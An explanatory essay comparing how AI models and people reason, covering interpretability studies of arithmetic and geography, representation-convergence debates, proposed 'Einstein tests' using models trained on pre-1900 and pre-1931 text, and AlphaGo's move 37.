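On other tasks, the model's steps looked more like a person's. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. A person would probably go through Texas too, though the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The model also planned ahead in about half of the rhyming poems the researchers examined. It had candidates for the final word, such as "rabbit", before it began the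 second line.

So one model can take human-looking steps in geography and odd ones in arithmetic. It is unclear how common each kind is, because the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### Adding by turning dials

Three other models add in a way that looks even less like the method taught in school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested them on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

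Inside a network, a number such as 36 is a pattern of activity, which amounts to a long list of values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that much of the pattern for a number a depends on

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosine and sine give the position of a hand on a dial with T marks. The dial with two marks shows whether the number a is odd or even, and the dial with ten marks shows its last digit. The term a by itself grows steadily with the number's size. The researchers call the whole pattern a helix, the shape traced by a point that goes round a circle while moving along a line.

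The network can then add by rotation. On the dial with ten marks, 36 points to 6. Turning the hand another 59 marks takes it round to 5, the last digit of 95. On the dial with a hundred marks it ends at 95. Trigonometry supplies the formula for this, since

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one holds for the sine. In GPT-J, the middle layers copy the two helices to the end of the prompt and combine them into a helix for the sum, and the last layers turn that into an answer.

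To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced its internal pattern for that number. Inserting the network's own pattern for the right number shifted its output towards the right answer by 8.34 units. Inserting only the fitted helix shifted it by 7.21 units, or 86% as much. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix had only about two thirds of the effect of the network's own pattern, so the network probably also uses something else for that task.

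The dials fit fairly well with what Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model, since the ten-mark dial determines the last digit and the straight line gives a rough size. Nikankin and colleagues, whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, describe these networks differently. They concluded that models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb in particular neurons and have no single definite procedure.

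On any of these accounts, the models don't add the way schools teach. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because it sets a network's inner workings against steps that a person can write down. Nobody has traced a human brain through 36 + 59 in comparable detail, and the brain may use a method just as odd.

### When the right answer is an unlikely one

Mistakes are also evidence of how a mind or machine works, and they can be compared without examining a brain. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that language models should show traces of their training in text prediction, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. They compared these traces to people's back pain and love of fatty foods, which are left over from evolution under very different living conditions.

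One test of GPT-4 used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". The steps for decoding a message are the same whether it decodes to a natural sentence or an odd string of words. Yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, meaning it was trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1's preview version. It did much better than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy on the ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens when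 the answer was unlikely, both on the ciphers and in three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words.

Rare tasks were less difficult for o1 than for its predecessors. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though it used far more tokens for the second letters. The difference in accuracy returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, for example, o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

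Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unknown how much of the effect remains in them. The nearest recent evidence concerns unfamiliar facts. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered database tables to contradict common knowledge, then asked models the same questions about the original and altered versions. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up one cell. On questions that required more complex reasoning, its accuracy was 10 percentage points lower with the altered tables, and at the hardest level it was 19 points lower. Stronger models also lost accuracy, but less.

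People have a similar weakness, since they judge arguments less reliably when the conclusion contradicts what they believe. The cipher result looks less human. An odd message would probably slow down someone decoding it letter by letter, and they might catch more mistakes in a familiar sentence, but it's hard to imagine a careful person's accuracy halving.

### Hard problems take both longer

Researchers can also measure a reasoning model's effort by counting the tokens it writes before it answers, and compare this with the time people take. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, from simple sums to puzzles with coloured grids. The problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens.

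Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report results for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1. Within a type of problem, the time people took and the number of tokens the model used had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This is a moderate correlation, accounting for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Between types, the correlation was 0.97, but it is based on only seven points, one for each type.

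The study drew several objections. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that reasoning models can write at length even about 2 + 2, and suspected that the token counts reflect learned habits of wordiness. Dujmović compared the inference to concluding that a bird and a car move in the same way because both take longer over a longer journey. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how effort is matched to problems, not in the underlying algorithm.

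Hu and Wang's experiments are fairly good evidence against the complaint about wordiness. They tested two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six types of problem. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models produced more tokens for a harder kind of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. People took measurably longer over a sum with a carry when it was written in digits, but not when it was written in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, which a mere habit of writing a lot would be unlikely to produce.

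These results don't show that AI systems think as people do. Adding three numbers takes more work than adding two by almost any method, so the same problems can require more work from two systems that don't share a single step. Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment on models that learned by imitating the written reasoning of stronger ones. The imitators' reasoning had the same form, but its match with human effort fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

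The number of reasoning tokens a model writes follows the time people take on some tasks but not others. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds this match on problems that ask for the best explanation of something, even after correcting for the length of the question. But in *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 items built around invented words, the number of reasoning tokens did not generally follow the time people took. On the coloured-grid puzzles, people spend longer on successful attempts than on failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models write more when they fail.

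When a reasoning model writes out "carry the 1" and uses the result, it is in a sense following the method taught in school, however its layers produce each token. But it is hard to know whether a model uses what it writes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 test of leading open models on mathematics questions, in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answer, though many others did affect it.

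### Which is the odd one out?

The best evidence of similarity between human and AI thinking concerns concepts. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du et al., 2025) compared how people and models group everyday objects. Someone who sees a dog, a cat and a hammer will usually pick the hammer as the odd one out, which shows that they see the dog and the cat as more alike. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the study used 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects. The choices came from people, ChatGPT-3.5, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model, which means it takes pictures as well as text.

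There are about a billion ways to choose three objects out of 1,854, so 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. The researchers filled the gaps with a statistical method that gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero. The method scores the similarity of two objects by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It then adjusts the numbers until the highest-scoring pair in each trio is usually the pair that the person or model kept together.

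Lists of 66 numbers were enough, and many of these dimensions had an obvious meaning, such as being related to animals or having a fine pattern. The models' lists strongly resembled the human ones and matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond mainly to faces or to places. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models came closer to people's choices than other models did.

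Learning from text alone leaves gaps in a language model's grasp of concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from Llama 3 70B to predict which of three objects people would pick. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and because people don't always agree with one another, the most accurate predictions possible would be right about 68% of the time. The model stayed below that ceiling and was weakest on visual qualities. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people and language models on about 4,442 concepts and found that models without senses fall short on what people learn by sensing and moving.

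Comparisons with the brain work in much the same way. Researchers record brain activity while people look at pictures or read, give a network the same material, and check whether items that produce similar activity in the brain also do so in the network. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* also collected people's judgements of similarity. These judgements closely followed activity in the higher visual areas of the brain, and models based on language models predicted them best. Such a match is evidence that the brain and the network organise the same things in similar ways, but it is much weaker evidence of how either then uses the information.

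### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis" to explain such matches. It states that as models get more capable, their representations become more alike, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see is an imperfect copy of something more real. A model that learns from pictures and one that learns from text would then converge, because both come from the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) builds on this to predict that if brains also approximate this reality, larger and better-trained models should match brain activity more closely.

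Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. One way to compare two models is to find, for each picture, the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and then the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model. The researcher then counts how many neighbours the two lists share. With 1,024 pairs and no real relation between the models, the expected overlap is 10/1023, or about 1%. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures how closely the pattern of similarities among all the items matches between the two models.

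*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that such scores can rise even when the models are no more alike. Larger models use longer lists of numbers for each item, and this alone raises CKA when there are few items to compare. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and deeper models have more, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

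To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.40 looks respectable, but if τ is 0.35, it shrinks to 0.05/0.65, or about 0.08.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test with 1,024 pictures and captions and 204 pairs of models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with size. For the overlap between neighbours, the correlation was about 0.85 both before and after. So capable models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are. Gröger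 and colleagues named this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

The argument continued through 2026. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend, so they consider it an open question whether the whole arrangement converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "already overwhelming", but says that nobody agrees on what they converge to.

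Some of the similarity between models may come from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. On CKA, a measure of similarity, networks with random weights averaged 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made them less alike. This is a problem for the idea that learning drives models towards one picture of reality, although Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is easily inflated.

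*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that two patterns can be correlated by accident, so a pattern represents something only if the system uses it that way. By that standard, changing the answer from Austin to Sacramento by swapping the Texas features is better evidence of a concept than any similarity score. The neighbour results are still hard to dismiss as accidents, since shuffling the captions would have exposed a chance match. But they don't need a Platonic explanation, because people took the pictures, wrote the captions and chose what to describe.

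### Predicting people and being one

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that we shouldn't expect models to think like people, even if they learn from people's words and end up with many of their concepts. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar as an individual. She has to learn a lot about drunkenness, but she doesn't have to get drunk. Getting drunk would make her worse at the job, because she might confuse one customer with another.

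A language model also has to predict many different people, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the machinery for this differs from the machinery for being any one of them. People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because their brains are so similar. A network that starts from random weights can't rely on that similarity. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the argument mostly to feelings and motives, but it bears on reasoning too.

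The usual reply, which Gröger and colleagues note in earlier work, is that similar data and similar training produce similar representations. This makes sense for a network that has to predict millions of writers, who differ in mood and opinion but nearly all write about the same dogs, cities and numbers. One set of concepts will help to predict most of them. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same features for a paragraph and its translations into French and Chinese, especially in its middle layers.

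The two positions are compatible if one is about steps and the other about concepts. The actress has the concept of drunkenness, and probably understands it better than drunk people do. Claude's sum also fits both positions. A schoolchild would understand its features for numbers that end in 6 or 9, but Claude combined them in a way that schools don't teach. It then predicted what a person would write about carrying the 1.

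The actress analogy fits drunkenness better than it fits reasoning. Being drunk would spoil her predictions, but when a text is the result of careful thought, doing the same thinking may be the most efficient way to predict it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that efficient prediction rarely works by detailed simulation. The route through Texas and the estimate near 92 suggest that the same network can predict some text by thinking as people do and other text by different means.

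Two AI models can have similar concepts and still reason differently. According to *Convergence Without Understanding*, models are alike mainly in the stages that take in a question, and not in the processing that turns it into an answer. They were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. So a model that sorts animals and tools as people do may still reason about them differently. To find out, researchers have to trace the model's steps for each kind of task, and so far they have done this mainly for very short tasks, such as adding two numbers.

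## Could an AI repeat Einstein's discovery?

Researchers can check whether a model arrives at a new theory, even though they can't yet trace its steps through a process that long. In an Einstein test, they train an AI only on what people knew before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. An ordinary language model can't take the test fairly, because it was trained on thousands of accounts of relativity and could repeat one.

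### The rules of the test

A great discovery spreads through much of what people write afterwards, so it is very hard to remove from a general collection of modern text. For this reason, *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed seven discoveries for an AI to repeat and confined it to a narrow set of data or software tools for each one. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) instead wanted to give the AI everything people knew by a certain date.

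They mean discoveries that changed how people understood the world, such as relativity or calculus. They exclude lucky finds like penicillin and anything that came from exhaustive search, which they think includes the periodic table. They prefer physics and mathematics because judges can work out whether an answer in unfamiliar terms is equivalent to the historical one.

The AI's developers fix its design and training procedure before a committee reveals which discovery it has chosen, so the developers can't prepare the AI for it. The committee, which includes historians of science, collects the knowledge available before the discovery and asks the AI about problems that puzzled scientists then. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the AI requests, if people could have done it at the time at a reasonable cost. The AI may give up, and nobody tells it whether an answer exists.

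Benrimoh and colleagues' example shows how hard it is to avoid hints. For special relativity, they suggest asking the AI to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had observed this effect in 1905. The theory predicted it, so the question would give away much of the answer. A May 2026 revision of the proposal keeps the example but now asks whether AI can produce transformative science rather than whether it might become superintelligent.

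Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to the journalist 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"). He suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity. 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026) describes another of his versions, with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the goal.

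The cutoff year determines how much of Einstein's discovery a model would have to make itself. By 1911 Einstein had published the principle of equivalence and some of its consequences for clocks and light. A model with that cutoff could read about his starting point but would still have to find curved spacetime and the field equations. A test of whether a model can also come up with the equivalence principle would need text that stops before 1907.

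### Models that stop at 1900 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained models with 3.29 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and then on old physics texts, in a project called *Machina Mirabilis*. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes how Hla then used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained it in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets, or quanta.

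When Hla described the photoelectric effect to the model, one of the model's answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But it mostly failed, and 张 reports that it usually imitated the phrasing of old books without connecting the phenomena. Hla even gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, a much bigger hint than Benrimoh and colleagues would allow, and it still did not produce general relativity.

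Even the near miss is hard to interpret. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discussed his view, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Hla's scores don't settle the matter. One version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, but Hla had saved it at the point in training where this score peaked, which inflates the result. Grading during reinforcement learning may also draw on modern physics and lead the model towards it. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the model was also trained on some text from after 1900, and Hla built a stricter version without it.

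*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with a later cutoff. Talkie has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The team chose that date because American copyright had expired on everything published through 1930.

Talkie has picked up information from after the period its training text was meant to cover. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list laws of his New Deal, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The team's filter for documents with anachronisms missed some. A modern document may carry a wrong date, and an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. One such footnote in a physics book could invalidate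 an Einstein test.

Training talkie to hold conversations exposed it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern website. The team hopes to use its own historical models as judges in future.

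Levine and colleagues haven't yet reported an attempt at a scientific discovery, though they suggest Turing's 1936 paper on computability as a target. The closest they have come is testing whether models with no knowledge of digital computers can write Python programs when given a few examples. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. This is much simpler than discovering relativity, but it suggests that the model understood what it means to undo an operation.

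### How much can small models tell us?

Hla's models and talkie are tiny by current standards. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Two of these go into predicting the token and the other four into working out how to change the weight. The number of operations is therefore about

6 × weights × tokens

For comparison, the table includes Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. The model with a 1905 cutoff is also Hla's, and *GPT-1905* describes it.

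| Model | Text up to | Weights | Tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1899 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-1905 | 1904 | 3.29 billion | 40 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2023 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Training Llama took almost 2,000 times as much computing as training talkie and nearly 90,000 times as much as training GPT-1900. Models of GPT-1900's size often fail at physics exercises even when trained on modern textbooks, so its failure to invent new physics is very little evidence about what frontier models can do.

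Developers can't fix this just by spending more, because there isn't enough old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Less exists from before 1911. Much of the text also contains errors, because computers have to read it from scans of printed pages. In the team's experiments, a model trained on the raw scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

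Einstein learned from far fewer words than GPT-1900 did, so someone could object that a good enough learner shouldn't need so much text. Benrimoh and colleagues make a similar point about the human brain. This is a fair criticism of how present models learn, but it doesn't show what a model that has read trillions of tokens can do.

Researchers can't make a frontier model forget relativity, but they can disguise a question about it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. The model was given two explanations of the same findings and had to pick the one that reinterpreted them in a new way. One pair set Einstein's reading of the equations for moving bodies against that of the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model was right 87% of the time when the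 real names were left in, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when every name was replaced.

The model kept a perfect score only on relativity, because it could recognise the formula with the square root under any names. On two made-up episodes, which it can't have read about, it scored 83% with the names left in and 25% without them, so meaningful names seem to help even when there is nothing to remember. The test had only 60 trials in each condition and used a fairly small model. Another option is to invent a world with its own laws, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) does, so that no text contains the answer.

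### Right orbits, wrong gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave a network a problem much like the one Newton solved. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained the network, which had 109 million weights, to predict the next position. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

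Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had discovered anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force and asked it to predict the rest. They then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was

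F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

and three of the five didn't involve distance at all. A comparison system that received the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because gravity accelerates all bodies equally, so the network could not have learned much about the planets' masses from their positions. But it could have worked out their distances from the sun, which most of the formulas leave out. Vafa and colleagues seem right to conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb that didn't carry over to new tasks.

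The result shows that a system can predict very well without finding the underlying law, as Kepler did for the planets before Newton. It doesn't show that networks can't find laws. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered his law of gravity from orbits. Those built-in laws were a large part of the answer, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates which built-in preferences lead a network to find forces. The network behind this result was also trained on no physics texts, whereas a language model with a 1911 cutoff would start with Newton's law and have to find out what was wrong with it.

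### Is abduction the missing step?

Zahavy thinks that a language model would fail at this because it can't perform abduction, one of the three kinds of inference described by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The other two are deduction and induction. Suppose every bean in a bag is white. Someone who knows this and takes a handful can deduce that the handful is white. Someone who doesn't know what is in the bag but keeps drawing white beans can conclude by induction that they are all white. Someone who finds white beans on the table, next to a bag of white beans, may guess by abduction that they came from the bag. The guess explains a surprising fact but may be wrong, since the beans could have come from somewhere else.

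Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he also grants them ordinary abduction, as when a doctor matches symptoms to a known disease. But he denies that they can invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He argues that Einstein did this by imagining what it would feel like to fall or to stand in an accelerating box. An AI would need something similar, such as a simulated world in which it could cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

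AI can now do part of abduction. Zahavy's example of a test for it is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to guess a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second edition, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Zahavy would answer that these puzzles come with examples, while Einstein had to imagine his own.

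Zahavy also argues that little would have pushed an AI to replace Newton's theory, since machine learning works by reducing errors and the theory's predictions had almost none. Astronomers had even explained away the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by supposing a hidden planet, Vulcan. A program designed only to fit the data would probably have done the same, because introducing curved spacetime complicates a theory before simplifying it.

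But a contradiction between theories can also serve as an error. Newton's gravity acted instantly, which special relativity ruled out, and Zahavy himself thinks an AI could find contradictions of this sort in the scientific literature. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) suggests building a system that proposes temporary axioms, works out what follows from them, and treats each contradiction as an error to reduce. Such a system would have had errors to work on in 1907, despite the lack of surprising data.

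### Other ways to make the jump

Zahavy moves from how Einstein found the equivalence principle to what any discoverer would need, and this is the weakest part of his argument. Einstein did say that words played hardly any part in his thinking. But other leaps in physics didn't depend on imagined sensations. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) takes up Zahavy's argument with the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy in fixed amounts,

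E = hν

where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Nothing in classical mechanics suggested this, so it was certainly a jump. But nobody has ever felt a quantum of energy. Planck got there by looking for a derivation of a formula that already fitted the measurements, with the help of a method for counting arrangements of energy. His case supports Zahavy's claim that discovery takes more than induction and deduction, and counts against the claim that it takes simulated experience.

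There is also another way to reach general relativity itself. In lectures in the early 1960s, the physicist Richard Feynman imagined scientists who knew about particles and fields but had never heard of Einstein's theory. They begin with a field for gravity in flat spacetime, modelled on electromagnetism. Since energy attracts, the energy of the field must attract too, so they have to correct their equations, and then correct them again for the energy in the correction. If they do this consistently, they get Einstein's equations without using his thought experiment about a person falling off a roof.

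Feynman's lectures show that this route exists, but they don't prove that anyone would have taken it, because he already knew the theory he was trying to reach and had physics that nobody had in 1911. Zahavy believes a machine could take the first step, proposing a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's equations, because he considers that step essentially deduction. So even if an AI couldn't make this discovery Einstein's way, it wouldn't follow that it couldn't make it at all.

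*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) states a related objection, that language models only recombine what they have read, whereas Einstein abandoned the concept of absolute time. But doubts about absolute time were already in print. Poincaré argued in 1898 that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events happen at once. A model with a 1901 cutoff could have read this, though it would also have read far more physics that assumed absolute time.

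A computer can also drop assumptions mechanically. If a theory rests on 20 assumptions, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to keep some and drop the rest. Zahavy suggests that current systems could in principle search such combinations for the mistakes that delayed Einstein. But most combinations don't lead to a useful theory, and it can take years to find out which ones do.

### Choosing an idea worth eight years

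Shalyt and colleagues think this choice is the real obstacle. They say novelty is easy to produce and see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity, citing an AI's disproof of a famous conjecture in geometry as part of their evidence. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity. As of July 2026, they knew of AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third.

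*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) helps explain why novelty alone isn't enough. A discovery is by definition absent from the training data, but so are countless falsehoods. A model must go beyond its data to make discoveries, but in doing so it will also invent things that aren't true. In the paper's theory, discoveries lie on a small frontier of conjectures with a vast number of falsehoods beyond it, but even the frontier doesn't fully separate the two.

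Good physicists can sense which ideas are worth pursuing, but Shalyt and colleagues point out that physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn it from. Training may even discourage this judgment, because human raters tend to reward answers that sound reasonable to people in the field, and a revolutionary idea sounds wrong until the prevailing view changes. Einstein worked on such an idea for years, while the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

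This is a better argument than the one from imagined sensations, because it concerns something that any discoverer has to do. But it is less clear that a machine needs Einstein's kind of judgement to do it. Einstein's judgement was far from perfect, since he considered the right field equations in 1912 and put them aside for three years. Shalyt and colleagues leave out most of this history. They describe him as starting from abstract principles and checking the theory only afterwards, which is close to the story he told later. Judgement matters so much to people because they can each follow up only a few ideas in a lifetime. A machine that could follow up 10,000 candidates and test each one properly could succeed with much worse judgement than Einstein's. It would still need a reliable test, and in physics the final test is usually an experiment.

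### What would a pass or a failure show?

The judges in an Einstein test compare only answers, so a pass would show that an AI had found some way to relativity, but not that it had thought as Einstein did. A pass would be strong evidence against the claim that only steps like his lead to the theory. If the AI had learned from text alone, a pass would also count against Zahavy's view. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) says that sustained success by such systems would suggest that scientific reasoning doesn't require an explicit model of the world. Zahavy could still reply that the AI had built its own simulator out of text, and researchers would have to look inside the AI to check.

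A pass could be due to luck or selection. If the developers ran 10,000 copies and a physicist picked out the one correct paper, the physicist would have supplied the judgement that Shalyt and colleagues say is missing. Benrimoh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making the AI declare that it has finished. The organisers would also have to decide in advance how many attempts to allow.

A pass would show that the AI's limits at this kind of physics, with the time and computing it used, were at least as high as Einstein's. It would be little evidence of the AI's ability in medicine or politics, where a superintelligence would also have to exceed people. Benrimoh and colleagues say that a pass would "strongly indicate the possibility" of machine superintelligence, which overstates what a single discovery can show.

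An AI's failure to find general relativity would show even less. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 had access to the same knowledge and also failed to find it, so an AI that fails might still be as good as an excellent physicist. It might also fail because it had too little text to learn from. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that an AI that fails with the text of 1905 could make comparable discoveries with today's text.

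A control would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues built talkie a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of training, but trained it on text from the web. The twin did better on most tests, though the gap roughly halved when they left out questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have understood. Researchers could ask such a twin to use general relativity on a problem it hadn't seen. If the twin failed even after reading about the theory, the old model's failure to invent it would show only that both models were too small.

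Shalyt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could pass historical tests and find simple laws in invented worlds, but still produce no new theory of the real one. The remaining laws of physics might then be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find soon, in which case the lack of a new Einstein would not be due to a limitation of the AI.

Historical tests will always leave some suspicion that the answer leaked into the training data. Benrimoh and colleagues therefore plan a second phase, in which any system that passes the historical test would learn everything people know today and then try to solve open problems, whose answers nobody has written down.

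## How do AI systems reach results that people did not?

AI systems have already solved some open problems, and leaked answers in the training data cannot explain those results. The clearest cases come from games, the design of experiments and mathematics. Useful questions about each case are how the system found the result, whether experts thought its method strange, and whether people could learn it afterwards.

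People explain these results in three main ways. Some think the systems have alien insight, or ideas that people would not have had and may struggle to grasp. Others think the systems apply human methods faster and across more fields than any person could. Still others think they recombine known ideas. These explanations can overlap, since a system might find a new combination by trying more combinations than people have time to try.

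### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. Players had long thought such a move gave away too much territory along the edge, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game.

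AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search. DeepMind trained the first network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through reinforcement learning on games against itself. The second network estimated who would win from a given position. During a game, the search followed the moves that the first network rated as promising and used the second to help evaluate the resulting positions. The search favoured move 37 even though AlphaGo estimated that a human player would have chosen it about one time in 10,000.

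AlphaGo started from human habits, but its search led it to play against them. This gives some support to the idea of alien insight. The same match also gives a reason to doubt it, because a person could evidently find moves just as unlikely. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and he went on to win.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version that used no human games, rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that players had worked out over centuries, then dropped some for others. Professionals have since copied several moves from Go programs, such as invading a corner very early, which teachers used to discourage. But a player can copy a move without knowing why it works, and programs of this kind have weaknesses that people have learned to exploit.

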